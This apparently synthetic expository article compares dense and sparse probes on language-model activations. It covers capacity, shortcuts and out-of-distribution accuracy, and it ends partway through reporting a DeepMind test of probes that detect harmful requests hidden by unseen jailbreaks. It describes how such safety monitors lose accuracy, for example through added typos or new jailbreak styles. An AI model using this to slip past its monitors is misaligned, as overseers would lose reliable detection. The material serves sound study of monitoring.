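# Dense and sparse probes on language-model activations: capacity, spurious correlations and out-of-distribution accuracy

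## What probes are and what makes one dense or sparse

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way from the text to the next word. The model stays fixed while the probe is trained. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) credits Alain and Bengio with introducing linear probes in 2016. Researchers have long used probes to study what a network represents, and companies now also run them as monitors. Google, for example, has deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model can double the computation required.

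Two probes can both classify a held-out test set almost perfectly, yet one may fail on new text while the other keeps working. One possible reason is the number of features each probe uses. A dense probe may give weight to every dimension of the activation, so it can add up many faint correlations that hold only in its training data. A sparse probe has only a handful of features to work with. Most of the relevant experiments contradicted the expectation of several interpretability researchers that this would make it generalise better. These results need careful reading because "sparse" has more than one meaning in this literature.

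### The residual stream and the linear probe

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it with a linear map and adds its output back in, so the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

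Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean something. A probe that uses only a few coordinates makes sense only if those coordinates are meaningful.

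The standard probe is logistic regression. Write $x$ for a $d$-dimensional activation from one layer. The probe has one weight per dimension and a constant $b$, and it outputs a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss over labelled examples, where the label $\ell_i$ is 1 for, say, a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one:

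$$L(w,b) = -\sum_i \Big[\ell_i \log p(x_i) + (1-\ell_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda R(w)$$

Confident mistakes dominate the loss. A harmful prompt adds about 0.01 if the probe gives it a 0.99 probability of being harmful, and about 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01. Once the probe is in use, its operator picks a threshold and acts on any text that scores above it.

A probe that classifies a text has to produce one answer from many tokens. Many studies use only the last token, assuming that the model has gathered the relevant information there. Kramár and colleagues define their basic linear probe as the average of the scores over all tokens. Another option is max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across the text and gives the probe those values to classify.

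The regularisation term $\lambda R(w)$ penalises large weights, with strength $\lambda$. With L2 regularisation, $R$ is the sum of the squared weights, $\sum_j w_j^2$, and with L1 it is the sum of their absolute values, $\sum_j |w_j|$. The L2 penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks. L2 therefore tends to produce many small weights, hardly any of them exactly zero. L1 tends to select features, because its pull stays constant as a weight shrinks, and a feature that doesn't improve the fit by more than it adds to the penalty ends up with a weight of exactly zero.

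Both penalties limit a probe's capacity, the range of decision rules it can fit. The probe's inputs and the form of the classifier also limit capacity. For example, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes probes whose only inputs are a few principal components, which are directions derived from how the training activations vary. A dense probe under a heavy L2 penalty may well have less capacity than one would expect from its number of weights.

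### Sparse inputs and sparse weights

If single coordinates of the residual stream mean little, a sparse probe needs some other set of features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual source. An SAE is a network that learns, without any labels, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gives the encoder as follows, with the notation adapted here:

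$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. ReLU zeroes the negative values, and TopK keeps only the largest ones. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of $x$ from $z$. The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$, and each of its entries is called a latent. Many latents fire on a recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of living rooms. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE by its width, which is the number of latents, and its L0, which is the average number that are non-zero. One SAE used in the paper, for Google's Gemma-2-9B, has a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 114, so on average fewer than one latent in a thousand is active.

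SAE features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on any given text, but a probe trained on them need not be sparse. Fomin trains a logistic regression with L2 regularisation over all 131,072 latents of an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. Only a few latents contribute to the score on any one prompt, but the probe isn't sparse, because different prompts activate different latents and every latent can have its own weight. It has 32 times as many weights as a dense probe on the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

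A probe is sparse when most of its weights are zero, so it uses the same $k$ features for every text and ignores the rest. Kantamneni and colleagues build sparse probes from SAE latents, mostly with $k$ at 16 or 128.

Even a probe on a single SAE latent draws on the whole raw activation, because a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ generally has a non-zero entry for every dimension of $x$. Such a probe is sparse in latents but dense in raw dimensions. A $k$-sparse SAE probe is still more constrained than a dense probe, because it has to combine $k$ directions that the SAE fixed before any labels were supplied, whereas a dense probe's weight vector can point in any direction that lowers the loss.

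| Probe | What it reads | Weights that may be non-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | Raw activation | All $d$ |
| L2 probe over a whole SAE | Latents, nearly all zero on a given token | All 131,072 in Fomin's case |
| $k$-sparse SAE probe | The same latents | $k$ |
| $k$-sparse neuron probe | Neurons inside one layer | $k$ |

"SAE probe" can refer to either of the middle rows. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Gallifant and others, who report an advantage for SAE probes, used the entire latent vector. Such a result is evidence about the dictionary, and perhaps about how the study pooled its tokens, but hardly evidence for using few features.

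### Choosing the k features

The approach in the last row of the table came first. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, brought $k$-sparse probing to modern language models. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. They had no SAEs and probed the neurons of the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. These layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron individually, which breaks the rotational symmetry and makes single neurons more likely to be interpretable. They probed for more than 100 features, such as whether a text is Python code, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

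They wanted to find where a model represents a feature. They argued that a probe with so little capacity can't easily memorise correlation patterns, an early form of the later hope that such probes would work on new text. But they tested their probes on ordinary held-out data, and a probe that is excellent at locating a neuron may still fail on a different dataset.

Finding the exact best set of $k$ features is rarely feasible, because there are roughly $10^{84}$ ways to pick even 20 latents out of 131,072. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues could prove their choice optimal after narrowing the candidates. Otherwise they used faster approximations, two of which are now common for SAE latents.

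The simpler one ranks latents by how differently they behave on the two classes. Let $m_i^{+}$ be the average value of latent $i$ over the positive training examples and $m_i^{-}$ its average over the negative ones. The score is the gap between these class means, whichever of them is larger:

$$D_i = \big|\,m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}\,\big|$$

Kantamneni and colleagues keep the $k$ latents with the largest $D_i$ and fit a logistic regression to those alone. If a latent averages 3.1 on harmful prompts and 0.4 on harmless ones, its $D_i$ is 2.7. They score each latent separately, so they can select two latents that fire on the same texts even though the second adds almost no information.

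L1 regularisation handles that case better because it weighs the latents jointly. One fits an L1-penalised probe on all the latents, adjusts the penalty until about $k$ weights are nonzero, and discards the other latents. One then refits the probe without a penalty, since L1 also shrinks the weights it keeps. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried both methods for $k$ between 2 and 50 and got generally similar results.

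*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another score, ranking latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a latent fires reveals about the label. It also repeats the selection within every cross-validation fold. Feature selection is a form of training, so selecting on the full dataset would leak the validation labels into the probe.

All of these methods rank latents using the training labels, so a latent that tracks an accident of how the dataset was assembled can rank as high as one that tracks the concept.

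### Noise, spurious correlations and true signal

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that help a probe predict its training labels. Noise predicts the labels of the training examples but not those of a new sample from the same distribution. A spurious correlation, or shortcut, predicts the label throughout that distribution, including the test set, but not outside it. True signal predicts the label both inside and outside the distribution.

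More data from the same source reduces noise but doesn't remove spurious correlations. Suppose a latent unrelated to harm happens to fire slightly more on the harmful half of a small training set. In a larger sample, the gap between the class means shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. But if every harmful prompt in the source is a command and many of the harmless ones are questions, a hundred times more data from that source will have the same imbalance, and the probe will only estimate it more precisely. Correcting the imbalance requires different data, in this case harmful questions and more harmless commands.

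The same reasoning explains why the two probes in the opening question can look identical. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a toy task in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network can use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position in the picture. All three rules classify every test image correctly when those images are made the same way as the training images, so testing on them can't distinguish the rules. An ordinary network trained on the task learned to use position.

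Language data has the same problem in subtler forms. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are the names of other people, a feature that fires on anything political can separate the two classes. If they are random tokens, a feature that fires on people in general can too. The choice of negative examples determines which wrong rules the training data can rule out, for both sparse and dense probes.

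### Measuring a probe, and changing the text

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives that a classifier correctly flags against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. As Kantamneni and colleagues explain, the area under it is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

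AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it can stay high even when a probe fails at the threshold an operator uses. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) re-tested a probe for malicious prompts after adding about three ordinary typing errors to each message. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Small differences between AUROCs near 1 may matter more or less than they appear to.

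Typing errors are a mild example of a distribution shift. Text is in-distribution if it comes from the same sources as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs systematically from that data. In the shifts relevant here, the text changes but the concept should stay the same. The most common test uses new datasets. Fomin, for example, trains on all of his datasets except one and tests on the one left out. Other tests change the wording, for instance by adding typing errors. Kantamneni and colleagues altered the spellings of names and also tested new languages, for instance by translating English prompts into French.

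New attacks are probably the most pressing shift for safety monitors. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, argue that deployed monitors face attack types absent from training. Smith and colleagues train on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training, and test on others. They also include hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding passage. Kramár and colleagues add shifts that come from ordinary product use, such as very long inputs when the training prompts were short.

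These shifts often occur together. For example, the OOD set of Smith and colleagues changes both the source datasets and the jailbreaks, so we can't tell which change caused a drop in AUROC on that set.

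## Why more capacity can mean more reliance on weak correlations

Smith and colleagues expected probes on a few SAE latents to lose less accuracy on new text, because a dense probe has more capacity to pick up subtle spurious correlations. A training set contains many cues that each predict the label slightly better than chance, for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, harmful prompts may be a little shorter, a little less polite, or a little more likely to lack a full stop. A dense probe can give every cue a small weight, and if the cues' errors are mostly independent, the sum predicts the label far better than any single cue does. A sparse probe has to drop nearly all of these cues, so if it has kept the feature that tracks the concept, it has little else to rely on. The dense probe should therefore lose the accuracy that came from the sum, and the sparse probe should not, on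 text from another source where length and politeness no longer correlate with harm.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but it assumes that the sparse probe has kept the right feature, which is doubtful. Simple arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on that assumption.

### A constructed example

The numbers below come from a constructed example, not from a language model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Feature $j$ equals the label times a strength $\mu_j$, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1:

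$$x_j = y\,\mu_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

For data like this, the log-odds of the positive label equal $2\sum_j \mu_j x_j$. So the best dense probe has weights proportional to $\mu_j$, and logistic regression converges to those weights as the training set grows.

Suppose one feature reflects the concept, with $\mu = 1$, and 100 spurious cues each have $\mu = 0.15$. A single cue classifies only 56% of texts correctly, but all 100 together classify 93.3% correctly, compared with 84.1% for the feature that reflects the concept.

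To see what happens on new text, let $T$ be the sum of $\mu_j^2$ over the true features and $S$ the same sum over the spurious ones. On a positive text the dense probe's score $\sum_j \mu_j x_j$ has mean $T+S$ and variance $T+S$. If the cues stop predicting anything, the mean drops to $T$. If they reverse, so that each one points to the wrong label as strongly as it used to point to the right one, the mean drops to $T-S$. The variance stays the same throughout. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are:

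$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{T+S}\big), \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt{T+S}}\right), \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-S}{\sqrt{T+S}}\right)$$

Here $T = 1$ and $S = 100 \times 0.15^2 = 2.25$. The dense probe scores 96.4% in-distribution, 71% when the cues vanish and 24% when they reverse. A probe that uses only the true feature scores 84.1% in all three cases. The dense probe falls below chance under reversal once $S$ exceeds $T$, which takes only 45 cues of this strength.

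Completely reversing the correlation is a harsh test, but a partial reversal is realistic. Hard negatives are harmless texts that share the surface cues of harmful ones, so those cues predict the wrong label for them.

The closest published precedent is about images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed data with one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many Gaussian features that each correlate only weakly with it. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% accuracy, but an adversary can reduce this to below 1% by shifting each weak feature slightly, just enough to reverse its correlation with the label. They also proved that on this data any classifier, whatever its form, that reaches 99% accuracy without the adversary gets at most 19% against it.

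They then tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated features. When they trained it only on features that correlated well with the label, it became robust without any special training. Adding more features raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its robustness. This is evidence in favor of sparse probes, although the experiment tested robustness to attacks on pixels, not to data from a new source.

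### The same example with the roles swapped

If the numbers stay the same but the meanings are swapped, the 100 weak features reflect the concept and the one strong feature is a shortcut, such as a formatting habit of whoever wrote the harmful prompts. The training data look the same as before, so both probes learn the same weights, but $T$ is now 2.25 and $S$ is 1.

The dense probe again scores 96.4% in-distribution, but its accuracy falls to 89% when the shortcut vanishes and 76% when it reverses. The one-feature probe picks the strongest feature, which is now the shortcut, and scores 84%, 50% and 16% on the same three tests. The table also includes a probe with 16 features, the strong one and 15 weak ones, because Kantamneni and colleagues often use 16.

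| What the features mean | Probe | In-distribution | Shortcuts vanish | Shortcuts reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong true feature, 100 weak shortcuts | Dense | 96.4% | 71.0% | 24.4% |
| | 16 features | 87.6% | 80.6% | 71.7% |
| | 1 feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 100 weak true features, one strong shortcut | Dense | 96.4% | 89.4% | 75.6% |
| | 16 features | 87.6% | 61.5% | 28.3% |
| | 1 feature | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |

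Nothing in the training set or an in-distribution test set distinguishes the upper half of the table from the lower half. The argument for sparse probes therefore depends on a further assumption, that the true signal sits in a few strong features while the shortcuts are weak and spread out. Smith and colleagues had assumed something like this about harmful intent, and later listed the failure of that assumption among the possible reasons for their negative result. It isn't obvious which half of the table real text resembles. "Harmful" covers fraud, weapons, harassment and much else, so its signal may well be diffuse, whereas a question mark at the end of every harmless prompt is a very concentrated shortcut.

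Whether a signal is concentrated also depends on the basis. Go back to the version with one true feature and 100 weak shortcuts, and rotate the axes so that one new feature is the sum of the 100 cues divided by 10. Its noise still has variance 1, but its strength is $10 \times 0.15 = 1.5$, so it is now the strongest feature available. A one-feature probe in the rotated basis picks it and scores 93.3% in-distribution, 50% when the cues vanish and 6.7% when they reverse. The dense probe's scores don't change, because a rotation of the inputs makes no difference to what it can compute. The same activations can thus favour the sparse probe or ruin it, depending on whether the SAE's dictionary happens to have one latent for the concept or one latent that sums up the style of a dataset. (Synthetic experiments with SAEs can test this directly, since the experimenter knows the true features.)

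The example also assumes that the cues make independent errors. If the noise in every pair of the 100 cues has a correlation of 0.1, their combined strength $S$ falls from 2.25 to about 0.21. The best dense probe then scores 86% in-distribution, 82% when the cues vanish and 77% when they reverse. So the dense probe fails badly only if the shortcuts are numerous and weak, make largely independent errors, and all fail on the same new text. That can happen when a dataset's positive and negative examples come from two different sources, because many small differences between the sources then disappear at once. It seems less likely when each class already mixes many sources.

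In every version, though, the loss comes from $S$. With $S = 0$ the dense probe would lose nothing, however many weights it had. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the models it analyses, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is due entirely to features that aren't robust, and that the troublesome ones are those that are also useful. Sparsity helps to the extent that it removes those features.

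### How much capacity a sparse probe gives up

A common measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which a family of classifiers can produce every possible labelling. For linear classifiers on $d$ inputs it is $d+1$, a textbook result that *Conditional Sparse Linear Regression* (2016) uses. Dense linear probes on the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B therefore have a VC dimension of 4,097.

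A $k$-sparse probe has only $k$ weights, but it can also choose which $k$ of the $W$ features to use, and that choice adds capacity. Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, proved that the VC dimension $V$ of such classifiers satisfies

$$k\log_2\frac{2W}{k} \;\le\; V \;\le\; 2k\log_2\frac{eW}{k}$$

With an SAE of 131,072 latents, a 16-sparse probe has a VC dimension between 224 and 462, and a 128-sparse probe between 1,408 and 2,929. The size of the dictionary has little effect because the bounds grow only with its logarithm. Doubling the SAE's width would add between 16 and 32 to the bounds for $k = 16$. At $k = 512$, even the lower bound of 4,608 exceeds the dense probe's VC dimension. However, the lemma assumes the features can take any values, whereas an SAE computes all its latents from the same 4,096 numbers, so the true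 figure may be lower. An L2 probe over all the latents could have a VC dimension of up to 131,073.

These figures matter for overfitting because, as Abramovich and Grinshtein show, the extra error from having only $n$ training examples, compared with the best classifier in the family, is of order $\sqrt{V/n}$ in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the dense probe's worst-case extra error is three to four times the 16-sparse probe's at the same $n$. Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004) gave a similar result earlier, showing that the number of examples logistic regression needs under an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

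But "irrelevant" in Ng's result means unrelated to the label, so the result doesn't cover shortcuts, which are related to the label throughout the training distribution. The VC bounds don't cover them either. They compare a probe's performance on its training set with its performance on new examples from the same source, so they can rule out a large effect of noise but not reliance on a pattern that holds in that source. The constructed example has no overfitting, because its weights are the ones that infinite data would give, yet the dense probe's accuracy in the first version still drops to 24%. The one-feature probe's accuracy in the swapped version drops further, although that probe has the lowest capacity of any in the table, with a VC dimension of at most 16 if it chooses among 101 features.

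A low-capacity probe is therefore a good idea when labels are scarce. The conclusion that it also improves OOD accuracy depends on the premise that the signal is concentrated, which no theorem about sample size establishes.

### Control tasks and memorisation

Researchers worried about probe capacity well before they trained probes on SAEs, but they were originally asking what they could infer about the model from a probe's accuracy. A flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from an activation that preserves the input, so high accuracy may be due to the probe rather than the model.

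Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags per word. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that a given word always has the same meaningless tag wherever it appears. There is no rule to find, and a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

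$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks", a linear probe got 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes do about equally well on real tags, but the network memorises far more. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on real tags at 97.2% and cut accuracy on random tags to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular regulariser for probes at the time, mostly didn't improve selectivity. The paper concludes that the usual practice of regularising until the gap between training and test accuracy closes isn't enough to make a probe selective.

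It is also notable that the linear probe, the simple option, reached 71% on random labels. Linear probes can memorise a lot.

However, we can infer little about OOD accuracy from selectivity. A probe that depends on a single shortcut may be unable to memorise random labels, so it can have excellent selectivity but poor accuracy on new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell whether a probe has used spurious features. That seems right, but high selectivity doesn't show that a probe has avoided them.

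Control accuracy also depends on the representation, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about a random task. A representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes it easy to learn a random tag assigned to each word. Hewitt and Liang had earlier found that linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

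A more recent version of the method tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. The real probes scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is much better evidence against a shortcut than ordinary selectivity, but researchers have to know which shortcut to test for.

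### Overparameterisation

The theory closest to the capacity argument comes from image classification. A model is overparameterised when it is larger than it needs to be to fit its training set perfectly. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this extra size affects a model when the data contain a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, the shortcut is the background, because most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They measured the error on the worst group, meaning the one the model classifies least accurately, which is usually a minority such as waterbirds on land.

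Their Waterbirds experiment is close to a probing experiment. They took features from a fixed, pretrained image network, passed them through a varying number of random projections, and trained a logistic regression on the result. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with only 90 projections. Models large enough to fit the training data perfectly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower.

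One explanation is that a larger model can memorise the examples where a shortcut fails. Suppose a training set has 3,000 examples and the shortcut holds for 90% of them. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the 300 exceptions. If the true feature is noisy, a model that uses it has to memorise some fraction of the 3,000. Each memorised example requires extra weight, and logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the solution with the smallest total squared weight among those that fit every training example. When exceptions are rare and the shortcut is less noisy than the true feature, that solution uses the shortcut. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so it has to classify them with a feature that works for them too.

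Here, unlike in the case of many faint cues, the extra capacity does harm by letting the model memorise exceptions, and the shortcut can be a single strong feature. The result also depends on the extra weight that Sagawa and colleagues gave the minority groups in training. Weighting the groups this way requires knowing the shortcut and labelling every example for it. Without the extra weight, small and large models both had poor worst-group error. People who train probes on harmful prompts generally have no such labels, so this work gives them little reason to expect a smaller probe to avoid the shortcut.

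Balancing the groups in the training data reduced worst-group error more than shrinking the model did. Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority examples until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where hair colour correlates with gender. An overparameterised network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full dataset. With balanced groups, increasing model size lowered worst-group error.

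### Why a perfect feature isn't enough

In the constructed example, the dense probe uses the cues because they add information that the true feature lacks. But *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) found that linear classifiers often used a partly reliable shortcut even on tasks where the true features determine the label perfectly. The paper identified two mechanisms that cause this.

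They call one of them geometric skew. Consider the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes using the smallest weights that leave every example at least a fixed distance from the boundary. Separating more examples takes larger weights, presumably because a larger sample contains more difficult cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to separate all the data with the true features alone, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the size needed for just the minority where the shortcut fails. If the minority is small, it is cheaper to put some weight on the shortcut, which takes care of the majority, and to use the true features mainly for the minority. For a shortcut with values $\pm1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

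$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1$$

If fitting the minority takes 4% of the weight that fitting the whole dataset takes, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then moves every score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that was 1 away from the boundary. If the two amounts of weight are nearly equal, the upper bound keeps the shortcut's weight close to zero.

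The other mechanism, statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite number of steps. Initially, gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature matches the label on average. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time therefore gets 0.9 times the weight of a perfect feature of the same scale. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative contribution, but only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it means training for $t^2$ steps instead of $t$. To isolate the effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced dataset and duplicated examples in which the shortcut matched the label. Duplication doesn't change the data's geometry, but neural networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the shortcut.

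Both mechanisms can operate with a single shortcut instead of many weak cues when the true signal is spread over many dimensions. A very sparse probe also does badly in that case.

### L1, L2 and correlated cues

The max-margin solution minimises the sum of squared weights, so these results are partly about L2 regularisation. L1 and L2 differ most when cues duplicate each other. Suppose that $m$ features are copies of one cue and the probe must put a total weight of $s$ on it. The L2 penalty is smallest when each copy gets a weight of $s/m$, which gives a penalty of $s^2/m$. With a hundred copies, the penalty is a hundredth of what it would be with a single feature. The L1 penalty is $s$ however the weight is divided, and if one copy fits the training data slightly better than the others, an L1-regularised probe tends to keep that one and drop the rest.

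L2 spreads weight across redundant copies of a cue, so it favours whatever the activations represent redundantly, whether that is the concept or a dataset's style. This spreading can help when half the copies stop working on new text, because an L2 probe loses half of that cue's contribution, while an L1 probe may lose all of it or none. L1 does remove faint independent cues, as the argument for sparse probes requires, but it removes faint true features just as readily. L1 also depends on the basis, because rotating the activations changes the sum of absolute weights but not the sum of squared weights.

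Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, later quantified the effect of an L2 penalty in linear regression. They assume that the label depends only on the true features, plus noise, and that the spurious features are merely correlated with the true ones. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they replace the true features of each input with an unrelated draw and check how closely the prediction still follows the original label. With more examples than dimensions and no penalty, this reliance is zero on average, because the data are sufficient to separate the effects of the two sets of features. A penalty creates reliance by discouraging large weights on the true features. Some weight then moves to the spurious features, especially if they vary strongly along a few directions, since small weights on them can partly make up for the lost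 signal. A very heavy penalty reduces the reliance again, but only because it shrinks all the predictions.

Limiting capacity with stronger L2 regularisation does not always protect against spurious correlations. Sagawa and colleagues found that it improved the worst-group error of overparameterised models, probably because it kept them from memorising minority examples that were weighted heavily in training. Bombari and Mondelli found that, without such weights and with plenty of data, stronger regularisation increases reliance on spurious correlations. They also show that a very wide random-features model behaves like a linear regression with additional L2 regularisation, even without an explicit penalty. In that case, adding parameters has the same effect on shortcuts as strengthening the penalty.

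Their result also matters for how people tune probes, usually by choosing the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-out data from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per dimension and uncorrelated true features, this penalty falls in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and increases as the penalty grows. The shortcut improves in-distribution predictions, so someone tuning on in-distribution data has no reason to remove it.

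## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues published their test of sparse probes in March 2025. The probes had to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the prompt contained a jailbreak that was absent from the training data.

The Google DeepMind team ran the test mainly to find out whether SAEs were worth the effort it had put into them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so an SAE's dictionary can't be checked directly. The team therefore looked for a practical task that had an objective score, could be described without mentioning interpretability, and might favor SAEs. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage over dense probes on new text, because of the capacity argument, but not on the training distribution, because a dense probe learns its direction from the labels and an SAE learns its latents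 without them.

### The dataset

The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of an open Google model, and the probes used its residual stream at layer 20, where results were most reliable. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model complied. A prompt with a successful jailbreak was therefore a positive example, and a probe that only detected whether the model was about to refuse would misclassify it.

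| | Training and validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests), Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), an over-refusal benchmark, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | AIM, role play, "cocky genius", a GCG suffix | Evil Confidant, Pliny |
| Harmless tasks built around a prompt | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
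| Examples | 4,046 training, 1,014 validation | 3,850 |

The over-refusal benchmark consists of prompts that sound toxic and often lead models to refuse by mistake. When Smith and colleagues had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set to make the OOD test harder.

The training set includes hard negatives, which are prompts that contain harmful text but are labelled "harmless" because the task itself is harmless. Some ask the model to count words. Others include the harmful text as one item in a numbered list of otherwise harmless instructions and tell the model to skip that item. Because of these examples, no probe could fit the training set by reacting to harmful words alone.

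A probe could still learn to recognise the phrasing of a task instead of the intent behind it. If requests to count words are always labelled "harmless" in training, the probe can use that phrasing as a shortcut. The OOD set guards against this because its hard negatives use different tasks and phrasing.

### Results

The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set, so it ranked at most about one in a thousand OOD pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the wrong order. This surprised Smith and colleagues, who had thought detecting harmful intent was complex. Max-pooling generally gave them the best results, but reading only the token that closes the user's turn worked about as well. They suspect that the model gathers the information about harm at that token.

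Probes on a single latent did much worse. The researchers write in their summary that such probes couldn't even fit the training set. However, they also mention that the best single latent from an SAE fine-tuned on chat data came close to the dense probe in some cases.

They then tried $k$-sparse probes. In the summary, they write that a probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training data and that its OOD performance is "distinctly worse" than the dense probe's, but in the main text they write that five or more latents largely close the gap, though a small gap generally remains. Either way, the sparse probes were near-perfect in-distribution and lost accuracy on new text while the dense probe did not, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

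In a further experiment, the researchers removed the limit on the number of features by training an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This probe can use anything the SAE retains, so any loss in performance relative to the dense probe is due to the SAE, not sparse weights. The table gives this loss in AUROC.

| SAE | Training | Test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
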